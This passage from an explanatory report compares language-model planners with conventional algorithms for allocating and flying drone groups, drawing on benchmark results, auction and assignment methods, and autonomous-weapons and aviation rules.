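The evidence for continued planning comes from DroneCATS, a benchmark that NAVER Cloud published in September 2026 in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. A commander model receives a map, along with the camera images and last action of each of four simulated drones. It writes one order per drone, such as to fly to a distant sign and read it. A separate model on each drone, called a sub-agent, carries out the order by choosing among four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it has arrived. The commander issues new orders every few steps and whenever a sub-agent reports that it has finished.

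The tasks have three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the drones must find a car with a particular number plate. At the medium level, they must find the right sign among four corridors. At the hard level, they must read three numbers in different places, add them up, and fly to the end of the corridor marked with the sum. A mission succeeds if any drone declares that it has arrived while it is close to the target and has the target in view.

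The NAVER team tested each model both as a commander and as a direct pilot controlling all four drones from a single prompt. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 was the sub-agent throughout. Figures are success rates in percent, with ten missions at each level.

| Model | Direct pilot, all levels | Commander, easy | Commander, medium | Commander, hard | Commander, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93.3 |
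| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 86.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.7 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.7 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.3 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0.0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 33.3 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned to fly | 3.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

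Every model except the one fine-tuned to fly did better commanding sub-agents than controlling all four drones directly. Speed explains part of the difference. A large model moves the group about eight times a minute when it controls the drones directly, compared with 29 times when sub-agents do the flying. Smaller models in direct control often gave all four drones the same action.

The larger models stand out at the hard level. In all 16 successes by Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the commander's orders included the correct sum before a drone reached the target. The other commanders often succeeded by chance.

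The NAVER team then used Gemini 3.7 Flash to test how much the repeated orders mattered. On the hard task, a commander that kept giving orders succeeded in 80% of missions, but one that gave each drone only one order at take-off succeeded in none. Four sub-agents with no commander succeeded in 10%. All these arrangements solved the easy task every time, so continued planning is valuable when one drone's result changes what another should do, as with the uncertain sighting at the farm. However, the sub-agents without a commander couldn't exchange messages, so the test didn't compare a commander with peer dialogue.

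### When the planner also has to manage the flight

The Bologna experiments gave the planner more to manage and got less consistent results. Each of six models controlled ten simulated drones in four missions, with ten runs per mission. In addition to irrigation, the models had to spread the drones over a rectangular area, with and without a function that calculated their positions, and arrange them in a star. These are the success rates of the four stronger models, in percent:

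| Model | Coverage with position function | Coverage without it | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, did worse overall, and neither completed an irrigation mission.

The two coverage tests used different standards, so GPT-5.2's higher score without the function can't be compared directly with its score with it. In the test with the function, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off its motors. A run without the function passed if no drones collided and at least one took off and landed inside the area. In the stricter test, GPT-5.2 often got the drones into position but then failed to land them and switch off their motors. Grok got them into position in all ten runs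 but ended three runs too early.

In the formation test, the team assigned the drones to distant places in the star so that their paths were likely to cross. GPT-5.2 had three collisions in ten runs, and GLM had two. All six models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones might do better. Even so, the collisions are a good reason to leave the job of keeping drones apart to conventional software.

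### From simulation to real drones

The NAVER team flew the hard task with two real drones because Wi-Fi interference prevented it from flying four. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six flights, Claude Opus 5 in three and Qwen3.5-9B in one. In five of the nine failed flights, the group didn't find and read all three numbers. In three, it misread the numbers or added them incorrectly, and in one it worked out the answer but didn't reach the target.

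The paper compares these results with simulated success rates of 80%, 80% and 10%, which suggests that little changed for two of the three models. But the commanders in those simulations had a map, which the real ones lacked. Without a map, the same models scored 30%, 40% and 0% in simulation, so all three did better in real flight. That doesn't mean real flight is easier, because the possible answers in the real test were printed large enough to read from across the room. With so many differences and only six flights per model, the results can't show how much worse a central planner performs outside simulation.

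The single-drone flights are a closer comparison. Across four tasks, Gemini's success rate fell from 64% in simulation to 45% in flight, and Claude's fell from 46% to 30%. Gemini caught a moving target in about half of its simulated attempts but in none of ten real ones, because the video and radio links added delay to an already slow response. The small model that NAVER fine-tuned to fly responds in 0.6 seconds, and its success rate rose from 31% in simulation to 55% in flight. Since that model performed very poorly as a commander, the results support using a large model to plan and a fast one to fly.

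*AERIS* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same delay by separating decisions from control. Small language models produce a decision every two seconds, in a fixed format with fields such as location, speed and altitude, and a controller adjusts the flight 50 times a second. In simulated tests on unfamiliar routes, the system brought a single drone to within 20 metres of its destination in 20.5% of attempts, compared with 4.5% for the best earlier method tested. On a separate set of routes, human pilots succeeded in 81.7% of attempts and AERIS in 25.8%. AERIS often couldn't recover after missing a landmark, and in one example the drone drifted off course in a narrow corridor and hit an obstacle.

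Those figures are all for one drone, but Lou and colleagues also flew a group of small drones indoors. A ground station turned spoken-style instructions into code for a formation, tested the code in simulation and sent it to the drones, each of which stabilised its own flight. The researchers show images of the formation changing shape but don't report a success rate or the number of attempts.

### Does central planning explain the results?

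Most of COHERENT's improvement over dialogue came from how it separated planning from action and used the robots' feedback, rather than from central planning alone. COHERENT reached 97.5%, while dialogue reached 60% with one round of discussion and 37.5% with two. Liu and colleagues also tested a plain central planner, in which one model chose every robot's action directly. It reached 62.5%, about the same as one round of dialogue.

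More recent evidence seems to favour distributed decisions. In *AeroWeaver*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a commander gives each simulated drone a role and a goal, but the drone's own agent chooses its actions and exchanges messages with nearby drones. This system scored higher than a central planner on all nine tasks, including coverage, formation flying and collecting and delivering objects. Central planning didn't save many tokens either, since AeroWeaver used fewer on four of the nine tasks.

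AeroWeaver's agents had a memory of which actions had earned high scores, but the central planner did not. Lou and colleagues also tested AeroWeaver without this memory, which allows a fairer comparison. In the coverage task, where a score closer to zero is better, AeroWeaver scored −14.2 with memory and the central planner scored −14.8. AeroWeaver's result without memory converts to about −18.2 on the same scale, worse than the central planner's score. By the same calculation, AeroWeaver without memory did worse than the central planner on five of the nine tasks and better on four, one of them only narrowly.

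The central planner also had to choose from all 22 skills, while each AeroWeaver agent received a shorter list suited to its role. So these tests don't settle which design is better, but they suggest that a central planner should receive only the functions it needs and a record of what has worked before.

### What happens if the planner fails?

None of these teams switched off the planner during a mission to test the objection that it is a single point of failure, but some of their systems have rules for what to do when a decision is late or missing.

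In DroneCATS, an order expires after the sub-agent takes six steps, and the drone then holds its position until a new order arrives. With more reasoning, calls to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 took 14 to 21 seconds, longer than the orders lasted, so the NAVER team ran both commanders at a lower reasoning setting. The sub-agents in these tests also ran on a remote service, so a lost internet connection could stop both them and the commander.

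AERIS instead reuses the last valid decision when a new one is late or invalid, while the onboard controller keeps the drone stable. That works well for a short delay, but Lou and colleagues state no limit on how long a drone may follow an old decision. In the flood search, Drone 2 could keep flying to the pumping station after the controller had received information that someone at the school needed help.

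The papers on UAV-SwarmAgent, COHERENT and the Bologna system describe no fallback if the planner is lost. UAV-SwarmAgent is probably the least vulnerable, because it assigns every route before take-off and could run its image checks on board. COHERENT assigns one subtask at a time, so its robots would soon run out of work. The Bologna system can warn a model that drones are still in the air, but the warnings come from the same agent program and would stop if it crashed.

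Holding position is safe only while the battery lasts. In the flood search, each drone should therefore store its current task, a time limit and a rule for returning to the car park in ordinary onboard software. A second computer could keep a copy of the table and take over the planning. Without one, the drones could still return, but the controller would have to reassign the unsearched sites by hand.

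## The case for leaving allocation to conventional algorithms

Reassigning the unsearched sites after a failure doesn't require a language model. Mathematicians have studied problems of this kind for decades, and some of their methods come with proofs about the quality of the result. Supporters of the hybrid design therefore want the language model to work out what the controller means, and ordinary software to do the allocation and the flying. Some defence officials similarly want to limit generative models to translating commands.

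### The assignment problem

Suppose only the school and the footbridge still need a search, and Drones 1 and 2 are free. These are the flight times in minutes:

| | School | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Drone 2 | 5 | 12 |

Sending Drone 1 to the footbridge and Drone 2 to the school takes 5 minutes per drone, for a total of 10 drone-minutes. The obvious approach of taking the quickest pairing first takes 16, because sending Drone 1 to the school in 4 minutes leaves Drone 2 with a 12-minute flight to the footbridge. The first plan also has a drone over each site after 5 minutes instead of 12.

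In general, let $c_{ij}$ be the time drone $i$ needs to reach site $j$, with $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 or 0 as before. The assignment problem is to choose the values of $x_{ij}$ that

$$\text{minimise} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every site } j, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every drone } i.$$

The first condition gives each site to exactly one drone, and the second gives each drone at most one site. If a drone can't do a task, for instance because it has no thermal camera, its cost for that task is infinite.

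With ten drones and ten sites there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a solver doesn't have to try them all. Bertsekas (1979) writes the problem as a linear program in which the assignment variables $x_{ij}$ may take fractional values. This makes the problem much easier to solve, and the best solution at a corner of the permitted region still assigns each drone to exactly one site. The solution comes with a proof that no other assignment has a lower total.

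That proof applies only when each drone visits one site. When each drone visits several, the order matters too, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The flood search is small enough that a computer can score all 60,480 plans. For bigger missions, engineers usually accept a good plan without proof that it is the best.

### Letting the drones bid

A central solver needs every flight time in one place. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of computers can distribute work without a central controller. A computer with a task to give away becomes that task's manager and announces it to the others. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Eligible computers rank the announcements they receive and bid for the tasks that suit them, and the manager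 awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner can divide its task and become a manager in turn.

In the flood search, Drone 4 could announce the task of inspecting the care home roof more closely. Bidders would need an ordinary camera, and each bid would give a battery level and an arrival time. Drones 1, 2 and 3 would bid, and Drone 4 would choose Drone 2. The messages have fixed fields, so no language model has to write or read them. Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic. A late bid does little harm there, since at worst the manager chooses a less suitable contractor.

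However, awarding each task to the lowest bidder can produce a poor overall plan. If a manager announces the school first, Drone 1 wins it with a bid of 4 minutes and Drone 2 is left with the footbridge, for a total of 16 minutes. If the manager announces the footbridge first, Drone 1 wins it with a bid of 5 and Drone 2 gets the school, for a total of 10.

Bertsekas's auction algorithm removes this dependence on order by allowing a drone to lose a site it has already won. Each site has a price, which starts at zero, and each drone wants the site with the lowest sum of flight time and price:

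1. Drone 1 compares 4 for the school with 5 for the footbridge. It takes the school and raises its price by the difference, 1, plus a small increment of 0.25.
2. Drone 2 compares 5 + 1.25 = 6.25 for the school with 12 for the footbridge. It takes the school from Drone 1 and raises the price by the difference, 5.75, plus 0.25. The school now costs 7.25.
3. Drone 1 compares 4 + 7.25 = 11.25 for the school with 5 for the footbridge. It takes the footbridge, and the auction ends with a total of 10.

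The prices are used only in the calculation. When there are as many drones as sites and times are in whole minutes, the auction always ends in an optimal assignment if the increment is smaller than 1 divided by the number of drones. In a later tutorial, Bertsekas points out that a single round can make the total worse, even though the final result is optimal. A controller who stopped the auction early might therefore get a bad plan.

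### Agreement between neighbours

This auction works only if the drones know the current prices. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms for vehicles that may be able to communicate only with their neighbours. The consensus-based auction algorithm gives each vehicle one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm gives each vehicle an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle.

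The bundle algorithm alternates between two phases until nothing changes. First, each drone builds a bundle by adding whichever site increases its score most, provided its bid is higher than any other it has received for that site. Then neighbouring drones exchange their records of who is winning each site and with what bid. The higher bid wins, and drones relay the updated records across the group. A drone that loses a site also drops every site it added afterwards, because the value of those sites depended on the earlier part of the route, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) explains for a later version of the algorithm.

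Choi and colleagues prove that the drones reach an assignment without conflicts, and that its total score is at least half the best possible. The proof requires that bids can travel through the network to every drone. It also requires the score to have diminishing marginal gain, meaning that adding a site to a longer bundle never earns more than adding it to a shorter one. The guarantee about the score assumes that the drones have accurate information about the situation.

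A plan guaranteed to earn at least half of the best score can still be slow. Suppose each site in the two-drone example earns 20 points minus the flight time. Both drones bid for the school, Drone 1 wins by 16 points to 15, and Drone 2 takes the footbridge for 8. The total of 24 points is 80% of the 30 earned by the best assignment, well above the guaranteed half, but the plan takes 16 drone-minutes, the same as choosing the quickest pairing first.

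Diminishing marginal gain is also easy to violate. Suppose a site earns 10 points, minus one for each extra minute of flying it requires. The pumping station is 7 minutes from the car park, so it earns 3 points on its own. It is 1 minute from the footbridge, so it would earn 9 points for a drone that already has the footbridge. The longer bundle has made the pumping station more valuable, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the drones might keep taking sites from each other without settling. Choi and colleagues give an example that satisfies the condition, in which a reward shrinks the later a vehicle arrives, so adding a stop can only delay later stops and reduce their rewards.

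Recent work shows that this problem comes up in practice. According to *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022), estimating scores by random sampling, a common way to deal with uncertainty, can break the condition. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the algorithm to groups of satellites. Its scoring rule doesn't strictly satisfy the condition, so it adjusts the bids to make agreement possible again. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) criticises the bundle algorithm for treating tasks as independent and lets robots bid on groups of nearby tasks instead.

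The guarantees of conventional allocation algorithms can range from a proven optimum to a result that may be only half as good. They still have an advantage over a language model's plan, because an engineer can check before the mission whether the conditions for the guarantee hold.

### Keeping the flight under conventional control

The same argument applies to flight. *UAVGENT* has three layers: a person gives instructions, a language model checks at fixed intervals whether the drones are still following them, and a conventional controller runs continuously. Under this controller, each drone compares its position relative to its neighbours with the relative position it should have, then moves to reduce the difference.

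The paper proves a limit on the error in the formation. If $E_0$ is the error just after the model's last check, then $t$ seconds later the error is at most

$$e^{-\lambda t}E_0 + \frac{w}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right).$$

Here $w$ is the largest disturbance, such as wind, and $\lambda$ is larger when the drones are better connected to one another. With an initial error of 10 metres, $\lambda = 0.5$ per second and $w = 0.5$ metres per second, the error after 4 seconds is at most 2.2 metres, and this bound falls towards 1 metre over time. The proof assumes that no drone gains or loses a neighbour between two checks and that the disturbance never exceeds $w$.

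The language model's mistakes add to this error. If it puts a search point 50 metres from the right place, the controller will still fly the drone to that point. The control rule also has no term that keeps drones a minimum distance apart, so avoiding collisions would need additional software.

In UAVGENT, conventional software handles flight, but the language model handles allocation, choosing a search point for every drone in the forest search. The paper demonstrates this in three simulated searches that differ in the missing person's location and the size of the search area. In one, the model's automatic correction enlarged the area during the search. The three searches illustrate how the system works, but they are too few to establish how often it finds the person.

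*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing protection against collisions. It uses GPT-4 to design drone shows set to music. A conventional optimiser, called a safety filter in the paper, then adjusts each drone's path as little as possible to keep it within speed and thrust limits and outside a zone around each neighbour. The zone also protects the drone from the neighbour's downdraught. In simulation, the calculation took 2.9 milliseconds per drone for a group of 10 and 23.1 for a group of 200.

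Schuck and colleagues also tested how much detail the language model should supply. In one version, it wrote coordinates for every drone. In the other, it chose from 12 movement patterns, such as a wave or a spiral, and set their parameters. They generated 15 performances for each group size and counted a performance as a failure if it had invalid syntax or sent two drones to the same place at once. With coordinates, about half the performances were valid for 10 drones, fewer than 20% for 50 drones, and eventually none as the groups grew larger. With patterns, about 85% were valid for small groups and 65% for 200 drones. When the software reported errors back to the model for up to two corrections, the success rate rose to between 85% and 100%.

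The patterns also gave the safety filter less to correct. In 15 performances with 20 drones, the filter moved the drones an average of 8.5 centimetres from the designed path, compared with 23 centimetres when the model wrote coordinates. A current model would probably write better coordinates than GPT-4, but a list of coordinates grows with every drone, so it still leaves more room for error than one named pattern.

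The team flew up to 20 small drones indoors with motion capture. *Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, which had already appeared at three live events. For the later flights, Schuck and colleagues calculated the paths before take-off, partly to make sure the filter found a solution, which it may not do if the plan is physically impossible. This is possible in a show because the music and every movement are known in advance. But in the flood search, diverting Drone 2 to the care home would require a new calculation during the flight.

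### Handing part of the team to an algorithm

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the hybrid design to allocation itself. The simulation covers a city of 100 regions, each 250 metres across, where a fire spreads and groups of people appear and move around. Drones and ground robots have to find these people and escort them to a safe zone. Each simulated mission lasts nearly 14 hours.

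The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.0, chooses which drones to hand over entirely to a coverage protocol, an algorithm that keeps sending them to regions at random, but more often to important ones. For the other drones, the model writes subtasks, such as inspecting a region or escorting a group, and specifies which must come first.

Software rejects any subtask that refers to a place missing from the map or depends on itself. A linear program then assigns the subtasks to the ground robots to minimize the total time. It runs again whenever the model issues new subtasks, with a small penalty to stop robots from swapping tasks for a trivial gain.

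In one episode, drones had reported people in two regions, and a robot was on its way to escort those in one of them. New observations then showed both regions empty and two people in a third. The model cancelled the escort, ordered searches around the two empty regions and sent an escort to the third. The model's contribution was to recognise that the old tasks no longer made sense, which a linear program can't do by itself.

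Mendoza and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one component and with two earlier designs, SPINE-HT and CoMuRoS. One step is 100 seconds of mission time.

| Version | People rescued | Mean time to rescue (steps) | Calls to the model | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.1% | 102.3 | 32.4 | 0.41 |
| No coverage protocol | 93.1% | 82.1 | 62.0 | 0.89 |
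| Full history in every prompt | 83.1% | 105.2 | 25.8 | 1.16 |
| SPINE-HT | 89% | 106.9 | 33.6 | 2.40 |
| CoMuRoS | 32.5% | 90.1 | 14.2 | 0.45 |

When the language model had to plan the drones' search routes itself, it needed about twice as many calls and tokens. It also rescued a smaller share of the people, but this could be chance, because the gap was only about two people per run and each version had five runs.

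On average, people were rescued about 20 steps, or 34 minutes, sooner without the protocol. This average includes only people who reached safety, so a system could improve it by failing to rescue the slowest cases. That can't explain much of the difference here, because the additional people rescued by the full system would each have had to take about 480 of the mission's 500 steps to account for it. Delegation reduced computing and may have saved a few more people, but most of those rescued probably waited longer.

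The comparisons with SPINE-HT and CoMuRoS are less informative because Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt the main features of both designs in their own simulator, and neither design was meant for missions without an end. CoMuRoS did badly mainly because the model stopped exploring once the robots had observed every region.

### Model against solver

A direct test of allocation would give a language model and a solver the same costs and compare the totals. Mendoza and colleagues' test comes close, but it removed the coverage protocol and kept the linear program. It therefore compares two ways of searching a city and provides little evidence about whether a language model or a solver should match robots to tasks.

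D-VLC's advantage over its conventional baseline is weaker evidence for the language model than it seems, because the baseline had no information about what a place was likely to contain, and any solver without that information would have had the same weakness. A language model and a solver can also work together, with the model estimating how likely each building is to have people in it and the solver using those estimates to allocate the drones.

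### Who writes the problem?

A solver can start only after the controller's sentence has been translated into an objective and constraints. In Mendoza and colleagues' system, the language model supplies the tasks and their order, while software calculates the travel times from the map.

*Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the model more of this work. The system first turns a written mission into a behaviour tree, a diagram that shows which tasks run in sequence and which in parallel. Each task has its own constraints and a completion condition. The model then writes Python code for the tasks that are ready to start, but it calls prewritten functions to allocate goals and plan movement. One allocation function reduces the number of crossing paths, but the default matches goals to robots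 by number, so using conventional code doesn't by itself produce an efficient plan.

On nine test missions, the system succeeded 78% of the time when it worked directly from the user's description. When the model first rewrote the description to fit a template prepared by an expert, success rose to 93%. Both versions already had most of the allocation code, so better instructions alone prevented about two thirds of the failures.

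For the flood search, the model might write: "Minimise the sum of weight times arrival time across all sites. The care home has weight 5, and every other site has weight 1. Only Drone 4 can do thermal checks. Every drone must land within 25 minutes." A solver can use these lines once software has translated them into the solver's notation and added the flight times.

### When the problem is wrong

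Critics object that a solver will find the optimal answer to a badly stated problem. The two-drone example shows how easily this happens. Suppose there are children on the school roof, and a minute's delay there matters $w$ times as much as one at the footbridge. Sending Drone 1 to the school gives a weighted total of $4w + 12$, and sending Drone 2 gives $5w + 5$. When $w$ is greater than 7, sending Drone 1 is better, even though that plan takes 16 drone-minutes and the other takes 10.

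If the model gives both sites the same weight, the solver will return the 10-minute plan with a proof that it is optimal. The proof is correct, but the children wait an extra minute. The label "optimal" could even discourage the controller from questioning the plan.

Supporters reply that people can inspect a formal statement before the drones take off. The controller can see that the school and the footbridge have equal weights, and can change one of them. Software can confirm that all six sites appear and that each drone has a battery limit, and further checks can run during the flight. In peer dialogue, by contrast, the school's priority might be spread over several messages or never be stated.

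This reply works better for mistakes in the statement than for omissions. A controller can see a wrong weight but may not notice that a line about power cables is missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even human experts have to add assumptions when they turn a mission into mathematics. The automatic checks in Mendoza and colleagues' system confirm that a task is possible, but not that anyone wanted it. UAVGENT does compare the drones' formation with the original instruction, but with a language model, so the check isn't independent.

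Showing the controller the consequences as well as the formula would help. The screen could offer two plans, "School after 4 minutes, footbridge after 12" and "Both sites after 5 minutes". A controller who has never seen an optimisation problem could choose between them, and the choice would show whether the weights were wrong.

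## What people should decide, and what the rules require

Four drones produce dozens of decisions in 25 minutes, and a controller who chooses between two plans on a screen makes one of them. People who design, buy and regulate these systems disagree about how many of the others a person should make. Much depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether it can be corrected. In the flood search, a bad allocation can delay a boat and a drone flying too low can injure someone, while a weapon can kill the wrong person.

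### When the controller doesn't answer

Suppose the software proposes moving Drone 2 from the pumping station to the care home while the controller is on the phone to the boat crew. If the change needs the controller's approval, Drone 2 continues to the pumping station. If the controller only supervises, it turns round after ten seconds. In unattended operation, nobody is asked about the change.

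Supporters of approval want the action not to go ahead if the person doesn't reply, because the person may know something the model doesn't. For example, the boat crew might have just told the controller that the care home is empty. Hunt and colleagues' cleaning robots followed this rule. A Pentagon official described US military practice in similar terms in a Bloomberg report, republished as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The quotation doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

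Suppose each drone produces one change of plan every two minutes, and the controller needs 20 seconds to read and approve or reject each one. With four drones, a change arrives every 30 seconds and the controller is busy two thirds of the time. With six, a change arrives every 20 seconds and the controller has no time for anything else. With more than six, requests pile up while the drones' batteries drain.

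Supervision avoids the queue because the person only has to object. The US military's doctrine for choosing targets, revised in April 2026, moves in this direction. According to NDTV, it describes humans as initiating actions in current systems, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". But the right to object is of little use if the person has too little time. A controller who needs 20 seconds to read a change can't make much use of a 10-second window, and watching several aircraft may also reduce their attention.

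One argument for letting drones operate unattended is that they can lose contact with their controller. If Drone 3 loses contact behind a hill near the farm, a rule that requires approval for everything would leave it hovering until its battery ran low. A supervised drone's software may instead treat the controller's silence as consent when the controller has received nothing. A sensible compromise is to decide before take-off what a drone may do alone. Drone 3 could be allowed to finish searching the farm and fly home, but not to accept a new site or descend below 30 metres.

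The other argument is speed. The April doctrine says that fast-moving warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It adds that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Speed is a much weaker argument in the flood search. Avoiding a collision can't wait for a person, but conventional software already handles that. The choice between the care home and the pumping station can usually wait 20 seconds. The military argument is harder to answer because an opponent partly determines how quickly decisions must be made.

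### Force against people

An autonomous weapon is usually described as one that selects and attacks a target without a person intervening in either step. Here "target" means something to be attacked, unlike the sites in the flood search. Some opponents of these weapons would prohibit certain uses no matter how reliable the technology became.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, objects to weapons that let an algorithm decide whether to attack people. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), says better technology can't fix the problem of an algorithm determining "life-and-death decisions". UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

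The ICRC also makes two arguments that do depend on the technology. One is that machines may misread context. The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and an ICRC adviser in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) doubts that current systems can recognise signs of injury or surrender as a human would. The other is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

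The United States disputes these practical claims in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* describes from Newsweek's reporting. The United States argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them. Testing could in principle settle which side is right about a particular system, but it couldn't settle Hinds's objection, because a government could accept everything in the American paper and still hold that no program should decide to kill a person.

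The proposed ban doesn't cover every military use of autonomy. In a working paper from August, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting systems designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch reports broad support for prohibiting systems that target people or lack "meaningful human control", and for requiring such control over all others. An unarmed drone group that divides up an area to photograph would fall outside both proposals, even if no person supervised it.

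That boundary is less clear when the photographs lead to an attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the "kill chain", the sequence that leads to an attack, as itself a weapon system. Under such a definition, software that only assigns drones to look at things could count as part of a weapon.

### One pilot and several civil drones

Civil regulators start with the pilot's responsibilities and the risk of the flight, and care little whether a language model or a solver assigned the sites.

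In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most small civil drones. As of 2025, it barred a person from piloting more than one drone at a time and required the pilot or a visual observer to keep the aircraft in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive either rule if the operator shows that the flight would be safe. Companies that fly drone light shows use such waivers. Public agencies can apply for a separate authorisation, and the FAA has a fast procedure for emergencies.

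In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for flights beyond visual line of sight. It would largely replace individual waivers with permits and certificates for the organisations that run the flights. A rescue service would need to check whether a final version has taken effect before relying on either set of rules.

The European Union sorts flights by risk under Regulation 2019/947. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no authorisation, but the drone must normally stay in sight of the pilot. Flights beyond visual line of sight usually belong to the "specific" category. For these, the operator assesses the risk and applies to the national aviation authority for authorisation, unless a standard scenario covers the flight. The EU Aviation Safety Agency publishes ready-made risk assessments to simplify applications. One of them, PDRA-G01, covers some flights beyond visual line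 of sight but limits each pilot to one aircraft at a time. A team that wants one pilot for four drones must therefore make its own safety case.

The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot can't intervene, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A drone group that replans its own search isn't autonomous in this sense if a pilot can still stop it.

In the flood search, the farm and the pumping station are probably out of sight of the car park. Under Part 107, a single controller acting as pilot for all four drones would need waivers to fly several aircraft at once and to fly them out of sight, unless the service had another authorisation. In the EU, the requirements could depend on who runs the search, because EU aviation law exempts search and rescue carried out by or for public authorities and leaves the rules to each country. A private company inspecting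 the same buildings a week later would need the authorisation.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't govern a military drone group that only searches for flood victims.

For weapons, the central requirement is that the design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive adds several conditions:

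- Each system must pass rigorous tests under realistic conditions.
- It must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, but the third official changes. A substantial change to an approved system's algorithms can trigger a new review, so replacing the language model in a weapon might require one.

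Some systems are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, which can unfold faster than a person can react. It applies only to systems that an operator supervises and that engage equipment, not people.

A commander can exercise "appropriate human judgment" without approving each action, by deciding beforehand which system to use, where, for how long and against what kind of object. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, which would make no sense if every engagement needed separate approval. Like the commander, a controller who tells four drones to photograph six sites within 25 minutes has made a judgment about every photograph without approving each one.

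The directive doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate in each situation. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Pentagon's statement that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself therefore describes a practice that the directive would allow it to change.

A revision may already have changed these details, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check for a later version. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews afterwards. Congress may also write part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee's draft defence bill repeats the phrase about human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility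 over the use of force". In June 2026, that text had passed only the committee stage.

### The 2026 review conference

International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

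The UN General Assembly votes instead, and its votes show much wider support for new rules than the convention's decisions do. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In a later resolution, 80/57, it asked the convention's members to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a text that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations. Such resolutions carry political weight but don't create a treaty.

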